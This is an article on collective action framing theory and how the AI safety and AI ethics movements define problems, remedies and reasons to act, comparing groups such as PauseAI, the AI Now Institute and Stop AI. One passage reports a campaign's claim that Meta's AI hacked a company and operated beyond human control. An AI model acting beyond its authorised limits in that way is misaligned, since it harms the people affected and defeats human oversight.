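# Collective action framing in the AI safety and AI ethics movements

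## What a collective action frame is and how the theory works

Collective action framing theory, a branch of the sociology of social movements, concerns how activists define a problem, propose a remedy and persuade other people to act. The American sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford developed much of it with several colleagues from the mid-1980s onwards. Researchers have since used it to study campaigns on subjects including nuclear weapons, abortion, homelessness and the death penalty.

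The artificial intelligence (AI) safety and AI ethics movements now face the same tasks. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and protesters who focus mainly on future risks of catastrophe or loss of control from advanced AI. These include existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Observers disagree on whether AI safety is a movement at all or a research community. The AI ethics movement consists of the researchers, advocates and workers who focus mainly on present harms from companies' and governments' use of AI, particularly harms involving discrimination, surveillance, labour and concentrated power. Snow and Benford developed their concepts by studying older movements, which show most clearly how the concepts work.

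### From grievances to frames

The term "frame" comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, author of *Frame Analysis* (1974). He used it to mean a scheme of interpretation through which people notice, label and make sense of events. For example, a passer-by who sees two men grappling in the street may take it for a fight, a game or a film shoot, and will call the police, smile or look for the camera accordingly.

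Sociologists of protest took up the idea to fill a gap in their own theories. In *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research* (2000), Pamela Oliver and Hank Johnston recount how scholars of the 1950s and 1960s saw movements as long-lasting panics or crowds. In the 1970s, resource mobilisation theorists rejected that picture and explained movements by their organisation and political circumstances, but they could say little about how participants came to see their situation as they did. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), Snow, Rochford and colleagues set out to connect the psychological and organisational accounts. They started from the premise that grievances alone do not mobilise people, who can live with a hardship for years as a misfortune. Before they protest, somebody has to interpret it to them as a wrong with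 a cause and a possible remedy.

A collective action frame is an interpretation of an issue that activists build to win supporters, gain bystanders' sympathy and weaken opponents. It is more than the sum of individual members' views, because participants arrive at it by talking, arguing and negotiating with one another.

### The three core tasks

In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) divide framing into three core tasks. Diagnostic framing means saying what the problem is, what causes it and who is to blame. Prognostic framing means saying what people should do about it and by what strategy. Motivational framing means giving people reasons to take part.

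The student campaign for gun control in the United States is a simple example. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. According to research summarised in *Framing Social Movements on Social Media* (Mendelsohn, Vijan and colleagues, 2024), student activists offered a diagnosis by naming lax gun policy as the problem and frequently blaming the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights organisation, for its political influence. Their prognosis was gun control legislation, with the refusal of NRA money as a tactic. Between 1.1 and 1.7 million people joined the National Student Walkout a month later, and a call to join it is motivational framing. Gun rights organisations emphasised the failures of law enforcement in the same shooting, a diagnosis that points to a different remedy.

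Diagnosis involves identifying a problem and deciding who or what is to blame for it, and activists who agree on the problem may still disagree about the blame. Benford found that peace groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both superpowers. Some research suggests that once activists settle on a cause, they regard only certain remedies as reasonable. A group that blames capitalism for the arms race, for example, is unlikely to be satisfied with a treaty. People can also blame one target and direct their anger at another, as in a survey where Dutch farmers held the European Union responsible for their troubles but were angry at the Dutch government or at politics in general.

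Motivational framing is a separate task because someone may accept both the diagnosis and the remedy and still stay at home. Benford identified four kinds of reason that disarmament activists gave one another for acting:

- severity: how bad the problem is
- urgency: how soon people must act
- efficacy: whether their action can make a difference
- propriety: whether they have a duty to act.

Some of these reasons undermined others. The more the activists dwelt on the severity and urgency of the nuclear threat, the less they felt able to do anything about it. They compensated by developing the argument that taking part was a duty, whether or not it worked. The AI safety movement may face the same difficulty, since its members also warn of a global catastrophe. However, it is unknown how often the pattern recurs, and Benford and Snow call for further research on when each kind of reason takes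 hold.

Researchers can code the three tasks in ordinary text. Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 1.85 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 about guns, immigration and LGBTQ rights, labelled 6,000 of them by hand, and trained software on those labels to classify the rest. They split diagnosis into identifying a problem and attributing blame, and prognosis into solutions and tactics. Movement organisations used far more prognostic and motivational framing than journalists or members of the public did, while replies contained more diagnosis than original posts. Such counts therefore depend a good deal on whose messages the researcher collects. Not everything an organisation publishes falls under the three tasks. *Framing Unionization on Facebook* (2025), a study of US trade unions, adds a category for posts meant to keep the union visible by attracting likes, shares and comments.

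### Reaching an audience: alignment and resonance

Frame alignment means linking a movement's frame to the interests and beliefs of potential supporters. Researchers distinguish four ways to do this.

Activists use frame bridging to connect frames that are compatible but have no organisational link. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund did this in the late 1980s with peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Activists use frame amplification to clarify or invigorate a value that the audience already holds, often with a slogan such as "We Shall Overcome". Amplification is particularly useful to groups whose views carry a stigma. For example, white separatists in the United States have tried to shed the supremacist label by speaking of love, pride and preserving heritage.

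In frame extension, activists go further and present their cause as covering other concerns that matter to potential recruits. This can backfire. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter, describes a California ballot measure that at first called for both a freeze on nuclear weapons and the transfer of weapons money to human needs. When polls predicted defeat, the organisers cut the measure back to the freeze alone, and it passed. Extension also causes quarrels within movements over ideological purity and who an issue belongs to.

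Frame transformation is the most ambitious of the four, since activists try to replace an old understanding with a new one. For instance, members of a Black feminist collective in the United States tried to overturn racist and sexist myths about rape, using FBI statistics and social science research as evidence.

Whether framing succeeds depends on resonance, which is how credible and salient (important to their lives) the audience finds a frame. Benford and Snow divide credibility and salience into three parts each.

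| Part of resonance | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility: consistency | Whether activists' claims agree with each other and with their conduct | The anti-abortion group Operation Rescue professed nonviolence but used tactics at odds with nonviolent tradition, which limited its prospects of wider support |
| Credibility: empirical credibility | Whether the audience can see something in the world as evidence | Chinese student protesters in 1989 pointed to Gorbachev's reforms as a sign that China could reform too |
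| Credibility: the speakers | Whether the audience regards them as expert or of high standing | Peace groups invited former members of the defence establishment to address rallies |
| Salience: centrality | How much the values in the frame matter to the audience | Conservative Protestants organised against pornography, an issue close to their core beliefs |
| Salience: experiential commensurability | Whether the frame fits everyday experience | Many Czech women had known paid work as something the communist state imposed, and feminist appeals of the 1990s had little hold on them |
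| Salience: narrative fidelity | Whether the frame fits the culture's own stories and assumptions | The Chinese students drew on traditional accounts of devotion to the community and self-sacrifice |

A frame is empirically credible if some audience accepts the evidence for it, even if the frame is false and the audience is tiny. Members of the Heaven's Gate group killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft following a comet would carry them to heaven, a claim that was credible to them and to almost nobody else. The table is largely a set of hypotheses. Benford and Snow found broad support for narrative fidelity across many case studies, but little research on consistency and no direct test of how much centrality matters compared with other factors.

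A master frame is a broad frame, such as rights or justice, that many movements draw on. Civil rights activists in the American South defined a rights frame that campaigners for women's, gay and animal rights later adopted. Which movements can use a master frame depends on how broad it is. In Chile, the left's master frame of the 1950s and 1960s dealt only with working-class issues and excluded feminism, but the 1980s call for a "return to democracy" was broad enough to include feminists and others.

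### Opponents and allies

Counterframing is an attempt by opponents to rebut or undermine a movement's frame, and it can change what activists propose. In 1989, Chinese student protesters expected the state to call them counterrevolutionaries and agents of turmoil, so they stated reformist aims and chose tactics that fit those aims. Counterframing may put activists on the defensive for a while, but it often forces them to develop clearer remedies than they otherwise would have.

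A frame dispute is a disagreement within or between allied groups over diagnosis, remedy or presentation. In the US movement against the death penalty, for example, one wing seeks abolition, while another, made up of litigators, tries to save clients one at a time. The two wings accept that they need each other but disagree on the remedy. In a dispute over presentation, the parties may agree on the facts and argue only about how to describe them to attract the most support. Benford studied frame disputes among disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, and concluded that they both damaged and helped the movement. Open quarrels between allied groups are therefore not in themselves a sign of decline.

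Events can also unsettle a frame. In Cincinnati before the American Civil War, arguments about abolishing slavery helped make riots seem legitimate, and the riots then changed which arguments people could make.

### Evidence that framing matters

The most systematic early evidence comes from a 2000 study by Daniel Cress and Snow, who compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight US cities. They examined which combinations of organisational, tactical, political and framing conditions led an organisation to obtain one or more of four types of outcome. Benford and Snow report that six combinations led to success. The most common condition across the six was a robust diagnosis, a robust prognosis or both, and no other condition appeared in more than three.

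The standard for a robust frame was demanding. *The Role of Ideas* illustrates it with a contrast from Cress and Snow: an inarticulate frame identifies "homelessness" as the problem and "the government" as the party responsible, whereas an articulate frame identifies shelter conditions and calls on service providers to correct them. The second would probably do better because it identifies people who have the power to act and specifies what they should change. However, the comparison covers 15 organisations in a single movement, and it shows only that clear frames accompanied success in combination with other factors. Benford and Snow say that one such study is far from conclusive.

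The sociologists Francesca Polletta and M. Kai Ho have argued that an ambiguous frame can be more persuasive than a clear one. One plausible reason is that people with different complaints can each find their own in it. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied the West German campaigns, similarly hypothesized that activists can address more social groups with a frame that covers more problems, as long as the problems plausibly belong together. These claims need not contradict Cress and Snow. Officials need to know exactly what a demand is before they can grant it, but spelling it out may split a coalition.

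### Criticisms

Benford, one of the theory's founders, was also one of its sharpest critics. In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (1997), he complained that researchers had mostly applied the concepts to single cases and had not tested them systematically across movements and over time. Much of the work consisted of naming frames. He listed dozens, from the "killer drunk" frame to the "feuding neighbors" frame, and thought that "frame" had become a cliché. He also criticized researchers for treating frames as finished objects and neglecting the bargaining that produces and alters them, for writing as if movements themselves could speak and interpret, when only the people in them can, and for leaving out emotion almost entirely.

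Benford also objects that researchers usually interview prominent activists, read newspaper reports or analyse documents that organisations issue. These sources all favour the views of leaders and overlook the rank and file, possible recruits and bystanders. Later work has met some of Benford's objections. Cress and Snow compared organisations directly, and Mendelsohn and colleagues included ordinary users of Twitter. The bias towards leaders remains a risk in any study that relies on websites and official statements, which are the easiest material to obtain on AI groups.

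Oliver and Johnston object that scholars use "frame" as a synonym for ideology. They define ideology as a system of ideas, not necessarily false, that combines a theory of how society works with values and with norms for promoting or resisting change. The abortion conflict in the United States shows why the difference matters. Opponents of abortion invoke the fetus's right to life, and supporters of legal abortion invoke the woman's right to control her own life. Both use the same master frame of rights, but their underlying beliefs about sex, motherhood and religion are opposed. A scholar who equates frame with ideology cannot describe how the two sides share one but not the other, and may also infer what activists believe from how they choose to present themselves in public.

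Oliver and Johnston's second objection is that frame alignment reduces persuasion to marketing. In three of the four processes, activists take their audience's beliefs largely as given and repackage their message to suit them. Oliver and Johnston argue that people learn an ideology over time, through study, argument and contact with those who already hold it, rather than adopting it because a phrase appeals to them.

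Snow and Benford, in *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, concede that they had given the relationship too little attention, but deny that they ever proposed replacing one concept with the other. They treat ideology as a cultural resource. Activists select parts of existing ideologies, emphasise some and connect them to current events, so the resulting frame draws on an ideology without copying it. They add that people's beliefs seldom form the coherent system that Oliver and Johnston describe. Framing also has a practical advantage for researchers, who can watch activists do it in meetings and conversations.

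The two sides agree on the main point, that frames and ideologies are different things and both deserve study. The charge of marketing is harder to dismiss. Snow and Benford answer that framing includes thinking and reasoning. Their definition does include them, but a researcher who has only an organisation's published messages will see how it presents its ideas and very little of the thinking behind them.

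The most serious difficulty is circularity. Benford observed that scholars tend to start from a successful mobilisation, work backwards to the frames activists used, and credit those frames with the success. If the only evidence that a frame resonated is that people turned out, resonance can't explain why they did. Studies of failure would help, but there were hardly any in 1997. A frame may also succeed for reasons other than the frame itself. Steve Valocchi, in a study of the civil rights movement, attributes the rights frame's victory over its rivals to three material facts: who controlled important funding, which organisation political elites favoured, and which organisations the authorities repressed.

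One solution is to measure resonance separately from success. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, did this by examining how closely protesters' own views matched the frames of the movement they were marching with. Frames that appealed to everyday life resonated more than abstract or technical ones, and frames that blamed a specific person or organisation resonated more than those that blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. This fits the contrast between "the government" and service providers in the homelessness study. However, everyone in Ketelaars's sample was already protesting, so the results cannot show whether such frames would have mobilised people who stayed at home.

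## What AI groups say: studies of their websites and statements

Websites and manifestos are the easiest places to find an AI group's frames because they are public and written to persuade. The most direct application of Snow and Benford's theory to this material is *Contesting the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, a short conference paper in which Taleghani and Faik (2024) analysed the websites of 39 social movement organisations concerned with AI.

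### Four types of frame

Taleghani and Faik sorted the frames by their main task (diagnosis or prognosis) and by whether they concern effects AI has now or effects it may have later. This gives four types, shown here with invented examples.

| | Present effects | Future effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | Harms frame: police software misidentifies Black suspects | Risks frame: a future system may escape human control |
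| **Prognosis** | Remedial frame: ban the software | Preventative frame: agree a treaty before anyone builds the system |

Taleghani and Faik argue that frames with different tasks complement each other, while the time dimension creates tension. The first claim is easy to accept, since a group that documents harm and a group that drafts legislation can use each other's work. The tension over time probably arises because legislators and journalists have limited attention, and a warning about one kind of danger can sound like a claim that the other kind matters less.

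Taleghani and Faik trace the variety of frames partly to AI itself, which is open to several interpretations and keeps changing. This means the line between present and future risks can shift. In August 2026 the campaigning organisation WeMove Europe told readers of *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) that Meta's AI had hacked a real company, and that this was the third time in a few weeks that an AI system had operated beyond human control. WeMove Europe presents loss of control, which used to be the standard example of a future risk, as something that has already happened.

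The scheme also has no place for motivational framing. A website's appeal to join a march is neither a diagnosis nor a prognosis.

### Ethical AI as companies and experts described it

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark studied seven high-profile statements of principle for ethical AI, issued between December 2015 and May 2018. They used frame analysis, as communications researchers and sociologists practise it, to identify the statements' assumptions about ethics and who gets to judge it. They did not code for Snow and Benford's three tasks.

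Technology companies were involved in several of the seven statements. One came from the Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, one from OpenAI, and one from the police equipment company Axon, which was setting up an ethics board. The others came from the Center for Humane Technology, founded by former industry insiders; academics and practitioners in Montreal; a research community working on fairness in machine learning; and human rights groups including Amnesty International, which helped to draft the Toronto Declaration. Only the last two groups are close to what critics of the industry would recognise as the AI ethics movement.

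Greene annotated the statements and developed the codes while reading, instead of starting from a fixed list. For example, Greene coded a passage on academic credentials as "expertise", a code that later split into technical and legal expertise. Hoffmann and Stark then grouped the codes into themes and looked for statements that did not fit. The team went back to coding after finding some of these.

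The study found that the drafters treated AI as a concern for all humanity but left its supervision to experts. The Partnership on AI distinguished "stakeholders" from "the public", whom the stakeholders would educate and survey. The drafters described AI as inevitable but also said that designers' values would shape it. The drafters examined design decisions closely but hardly considered business decisions.

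According to Greene and colleagues, the statements treated building better as the only ethical course, and none offered "not building" as an alternative. The closest was the Toronto Declaration, whose drafters asked companies to consider not deploying a system if the risk of discrimination was too high or impossible to reduce. Axon's chief executive said it would be naive to deny the police new technologies, and made clear that the company's ethics board had no veto.

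The drafters had nevertheless adopted much of their critics' language. They repeated the argument, which scholars had made for decades, that people build values into technology and should answer for the results, but they often left out the scholars' aim of social justice. Facial recognition is the clearest case. After researchers showed that the technology had difficulty recognising Black people, companies such as Microsoft promised "inclusivity" and better accuracy across skin tones. The technologist Nabil Hassein asked whose interests it would serve if machines could reliably identify Black people. In Snow and Benford's terms, which Greene and colleagues do not use here, the companies accepted part of the diagnosis and added their own prognosis.

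Seven documents are a small sample, and the absence of "not building" is less surprising in statements that AI companies helped write, as Greene and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest that the groups behind the statements excluded critical researchers, but they had no access to decisions about whom to invite and call this speculation. The study is best read as a record of how a group of companies and experts described ethical AI up to 2018. Some activists have since made "not building" their central demand.

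### Two current texts side by side

PauseAI, one of those activist groups, is an international protest network founded in 2023. Its *Theory of Change* explains how it hopes to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, published a roadmap for advocates in 2025. The table applies the three core tasks to both texts, using Benford's four reasons to act for the motivational task. The coding is illustrative and does not come from a published study, and neither group uses these categories.

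| | PauseAI | AI Now Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: the problem | Developers are racing to build systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe | A few companies use AI to gather power at the expense of working people |
| Diagnosis: who is to blame | Competition between companies and between countries; people's failure to grasp the danger | The AI industry, Big Tech and their political allies, Elon Musk among them |
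| Prognosis: the remedy | A global halt until development is safe and under democratic control | Bans on the most harmful uses, strict enforcement of existing law, and a duty on companies to prove their systems harmless |
| Prognosis: the strategy | Protests, lobbying by volunteers, local groups, public information | Union bargaining, campaigns against data centres, alliances with other movements |
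| Severity | Mentioned briefly ("how bad things can get") | Pollution, lower wages, dismantled public services |
| Urgency | AI is improving faster than even experts expect | Technology companies already have a role in the federal government |
| Efficacy | Past treaties banned blinding lasers and CFCs; even small protests get good press coverage | Screenwriters won contract terms on AI; nurses stopped a hospital system that underestimated how sick patients were |
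| Propriety | Politicians should feel responsible; volunteers' own duty hardly appears | Workers and unions must help defend the public |

PauseAI and the AI Now Institute have more in common than their reputations suggest. Both reject the idea that AI's course is inevitable, and both want it under democratic control. Both also place the burden of proof on AI developers. PauseAI wants frontier development stopped until people know how to do it safely, and the AI Now Institute wants companies to show at every stage that their systems work as claimed and do no harm.

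The groups disagree about what is to blame. PauseAI writes that people inside AI companies tend to understand the risks but have strong incentives to work on capabilities instead of safety. On this account, the race between companies is to blame, and the remedy has to be international because a company that stopped alone would fall behind. The AI Now Institute describes its subject as "a fight about power, not progress", and holds that investment in AI serves to hoard power for a few. A treaty that halted frontier training would not solve that problem if it left the same companies in charge of prices, wages and public services, and a ban on using surveillance data to set wages would do little to slow the race.

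The groups draw opposite conclusions from the concentration of the AI industry. The AI Now Institute considers it a large part of what is wrong. PauseAI sees it as an opportunity, because Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so a halt at any one of the three would stop all AI developers.

Earlier research does not clearly show which frame is better. Ketelaars's finding about the appeal of specific culprits favours the AI Now Institute over a group that blames a race to build AI. But PauseAI is very specific about its remedy. It names three companies with the power to act and says what each should do, much as the more successful homelessness groups did.

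The comparison also suggests that the movements disagree at least as much about blame as about timing. PauseAI's text falls mostly under risks and preventative frames, and the AI Now Institute's under harms and remedial ones. The institute complains that prominent warnings about existential risk are often disconnected from people's material lives, which supports Taleghani and Faik's claim that time divides the movements. But in the same sentence it makes the same complaint about narrowly technical discussions of bias, which is a present harm.

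The disarmament activists Benford studied appealed to duty to offset the helplessness that their warnings produced. PauseAI's organisers write far more about efficacy than about severity, and they almost never appeal to their volunteers' duty. They may have found another way to counter helplessness, or they may put the frightening material on other pages of the site.

### Disputes over remedy and tactics

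Groups that share PauseAI's diagnosis disagree about what to do. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in November 2025 by the AI news outlet Transformer, compares three of them.

| Group | Founded | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 2023 | Lawful protest, mostly small demonstrations outside AI companies' offices |
| Stop AI | 2024 | Civil disobedience, including blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices |
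| ControlAI | 2023 | No demonstrations; advertising and private persuasion of politicians |

PauseAI says Stop AI's founders started the group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them carry out illegal direct action. This is a frame dispute over strategy. The two groups also propose different remedies, at least in emphasis. PauseAI asks for a temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems, whereas Stop AI grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most tasks).

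Stop AI's members have also criticised others who warn about AI. One climbed on stage at a conference of effective altruists, a philanthropic community that provides much of the funding for AI safety, and insulted the speaker and the audience. ControlAI criticises the same community in writing, and devotes more than 500 words to criticising the community's main funder, Coefficient Giving. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own largest funder.

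The split sharpened in November 2025, when OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after alleged threats from a person linked to Stop AI. Stop AI denounced the person and said it had informed the authorities. PauseAI US, a separate organisation from the international PauseAI, stressed its commitment to nonviolence and the law. Supporters of PauseAI also objected to Transformer's label "anti-AI", saying that many members were technology enthusiasts who opposed only AGI. That dispute was about presentation rather than anyone's diagnosis or remedy.

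The argument about tactics continues. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) reported on 2 December that a 22-year-old protester had reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and described a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. In framing terms, this gap is a problem of consistency, which is part of credibility. People who warn that humanity may be about to die but use only mild tactics can seem insincere. Escalation, however, may convince bystanders that the group is dangerous.

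Some sympathisers doubt that a public movement is wise. In the comments under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a 2026 appeal for support by PauseAI's organisers, one reader passed on a worry from a private chat group that activists who gather public support for a ban may lose control of that support to more skilful political actors. AI companies might, for instance, set up a sham self-regulatory body and use it to shut out competitors. Someone in the same chat preferred diplomacy behind the scenes. The organisers replied that cooptation was a real threat, and that a precise demand and well-trained members would guard against it. Greene and colleagues had seen critics' vocabulary coopted in a similar way, so the worry has some basis. However, private negotiators can be captured too, and several commenters pointed out that the risk does not justify doing nothing.

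### "Justice" as a bridge

Environmental campaigners offer an example of cooperation. *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* (Low, 2026) analysed nine interviews and eight reports and other documents from organisations including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and several smaller groups combining digital and environmental work. Low coded the material by theme and did not use Snow and Benford's categories, but the main finding closely matches what they call frame bridging.

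The word "justice" connected the concerns of digital rights, energy and climate campaigners. Digital rights campaigners talk about surveillance and the misuse of data. Energy campaigners ask who gets scarce renewable electricity, and some want hospitals, schools and households to come before AI. Climate campaigners point to emissions and to communities near mines and data centres. The reports linked these concerns by arguing that the same poor or vulnerable communities suffer from weak environmental and labour rules and from data surveillance. One group, Engine Room, had already proposed a shared term in 2022, "extractivism", for taking both minerals and data from people and places. More than 130 organisations later signed a joint statement with 15 demands for an AI summit in Paris.

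The link between climate and AI campaigning is weak in places. One interviewee recalled meetings on AI where people discussed racial bias, inequality and the collapse of democracy but left little room for the climate. Friends of the Earth's branch for England, Wales and Northern Ireland encouraged campaigners to experiment with AI, and WWF's Swedish branch published a report on how AI could assist a green transformation. Greenpeace and its closest partners were more wary of the technology. A broad word like "justice" can unite such groups partly because it leaves open whether they should use AI at all. Low found that the groups wanted an overview of one another's work more than a consensus, and one interviewee feared that groups working separately would be "divided and conquered".

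Other campaigners combine more issues. The British group behind Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* called a march in London for 5 December 2026 over misinformation, surveillance, copyright, data centres and environmental damage, and invited anyone concerned about AI. It proposes democratic oversight as the remedy for all of these. WeMove Europe goes further and connects the two camps that Taleghani and Faik expect to be in tension. Its petition blames "tech billionaires", a diagnosis close to the AI Now Institute's, and asks for a temporary pause on the most powerful AI until governments have drafted a global treaty, a remedy close to PauseAI's. It also demands that companies be legally liable and that AI be developed for the common good, not for investors' profit. At least some campaigners therefore see no contradiction between the two frames, though this doesn't show whether members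 of either movement accept the combination.

### The limits of reading published texts

Members may not share the views on their organisation's website. In the discussion under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other AI risks or grievances. The organisers still focus on extinction when they talk to politicians and journalists, and they try to return to it when somebody raises data centres. This is one person's estimate for one country, but a researcher who coded only the group's public statements would record a single diagnosis and miss the range of concerns among its recruits.

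A group's silence on AI can also be misleading. Almost none of Low's interviewees could confirm that their organisation had a public position on AI, but all described efforts to form one. One interviewee explained that campaigners rely on social media, where it is extremely hard to publish anything more nuanced than a demand to stop something now, so a blunt slogan may reflect the medium more than the campaigners' thinking. Directories of groups don't solve the problem. Most groups wrote their own entries in the roundup that Gates compiled in November (*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, 2026), and nobody had independently verified their claims.

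Nor can a website show whether it persuaded anyone. Researchers need experiments or studies of protest turnout for that.

The coder's categories also shape the result. Sorting groups by time puts the AI Now Institute with an engineer who measures bias in hiring software, because both are concerned with present harms, but sorting them by blame puts the two far apart. Greene and colleagues were looking for assumptions, so they noticed that nobody proposed "not building". A researcher who only tagged each sentence as diagnosis or prognosis could easily have missed it. The coding of PauseAI's text has the same weakness. The passage on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML is coded above as part of the remedy, but volunteers also learn from it that persuading a single company might be enough, so a second coder could reasonably file it under efficacy.

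## How the camps compete to define the problem: interviews, observation and text collections

Websites show finished frames. To see how people arrive at a frame and defend it against rivals, researchers have to look at where those people meet, recruit one another and publish.

### How AI safety recruits people and keeps a shared diagnosis

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues did this for AI safety in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), which Ahmed had presented while in progress at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four sites of the community's activity:

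- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- forecasting of AI progress
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions.

They illustrate recruitment with an imaginary computer science student who is uneasy about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence* and follows forum debates about AI and the future of humanity. The student then decides to make a career of reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models at a technology company, while still reading the forums in the evenings.

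Ahmed and colleagues use the theory of epistemic cultures, but their sites fit Snow and Benford's three core tasks fairly well. The student arrives with a vague worry, and the books and forums turn it into a specific diagnosis. Career advisers offer an action one person can take, which is motivational framing. Forecasters probably add urgency by putting dates on the danger. Prize organisers choose the questions, so entrants work within the organisers' diagnosis, at least for a while.

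Recruits then have a reason to recruit others. *Why field builders need more skin in the game*, an essay by someone inside the field, calls this reasoning a "pyramid scheme argument", in which a newcomer who brings in two like-minded people has doubled their own impact. The essay finds some truth in this but points out that if everyone followed it, nobody would be left to do the research.

This process is closer to what Oliver and Johnston call learning an ideology than to adopting a slogan. It may also explain why members' views are more uniform than those of PauseAI's recruits, many of whom join with other grievances and keep them. Money also helped the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes (longtermists hold that protecting the distant future is a moral priority). His fund closed when his company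 went bankrupt, but the community survived.

Whether the AI safety community is a social movement depends on how its members exert influence. A movement usually needs many supporters, whereas an epistemic community needs officials, executives and journalists to accept its members as experts. Ahmed and colleagues attribute AI safety's lasting influence to the spread of its members through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. For much of the community's history, its frames therefore had to resonate with able students, funders and officials much more than with the general public.

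Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) analysed six years of activism by AI researchers and engineers, both as an epistemic community and as workers bargaining with employers. It concluded that their successes depended on a coherent shared culture and high demand for their scarce talent. Protest groups such as PauseAI have since taken the community's diagnosis to the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) suggests that the movement did things in the wrong order, because a technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action.

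People in and around AI safety have largely accepted the charge of insularity. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to Ahmed and colleagues, who had noted the community's reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would document their work, share their research materials publicly and let outsiders check their claims, so that even a tight-knit community might be open to challenge. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* presents separation from academia as a trade-off in which researchers shed academia's baggage but perhaps also some of its strengths. A reader replied on Transformer that the field had never developed language for outsiders and relied on abstract calculations about billions of future lives, with few human stories. In Snow and Benford's terms, the reader was complaining of low experiential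 commensurability.

None of these replies disputes the description. On one of the community's forums, the few readers who commented on the paper's abstract complained mainly that it was hard to read. The description comes from critics, however. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI ideology and the consolidation of power. In *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI"*, the editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so their work cannot show whether that community is any less insular.

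### Separate networks of researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5% matched keywords from both lists.

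Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration by co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the sample, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Chains of co-authors also linked the camps less often than expected by chance. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% when the camp labels were shuffled at random.

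Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few brokers. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, not from the divide between safety and ethics. The 83.1% figure is also hard to reconcile with their finding that 51% of the authors had a mixed record. Many researchers evidently work on both safety and ethics, or at least use both vocabularies.

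The sample leaves out preprints, journals and company reports, so it misses much of what AI safety researchers write. The authors also caution that co-authorship does not capture intellectual influence. A safety researcher may read and cite ethics papers for years without writing one.

Even so, such a gap would help to keep two diagnoses separate. People arrive at collective action frames by talking and negotiating, and co-authors have to agree on what problem their paper addresses. Researchers who write only with their own side rarely have to answer the other side's questions. Roytburg and Miller summarise the difference between the diagnoses as one between control and justice. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for historical inequities that the system's makers have built in and spread. If a hiring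 program rejected most women, for example, safety researchers might ask what the program had learned to maximise, while ethics researchers might ask who had been hired in the past and who decided to automate hiring.

Each side also has a standard objection to the other. Ethics researchers object that extinction warnings distract from present harms, a claim that others have since tested by experiment. Some engineers object that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system, which is a complaint about prognosis. Disagreement about the problem could be a cause of the separation between groups of co-authors rather than a result of it, since people who already disagree are unlikely to write papers together. A map of co-authors can't show which came first.

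### How AI professionals argue about the same questions

The camps are a small part of the AI workforce. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied how people in the wider profession make sense of AI. They conducted 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with data scientists, managers, engineers and others found through LinkedIn events. Thirteen people took part in both years. They also analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts between 2018 and April 2023.

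Anthis and colleagues draw on Snow and Benford's work on resonance and alignment, but do not code for the three core tasks. Their "atomic frames" are clusters of words that software grouped by related meaning. The "Existential Risk" cluster on Twitter includes "take over", "destroy", "utopia" and "wipe out". Such a cluster identifies a subject but not whom anyone blames, and that information comes from the interviews.

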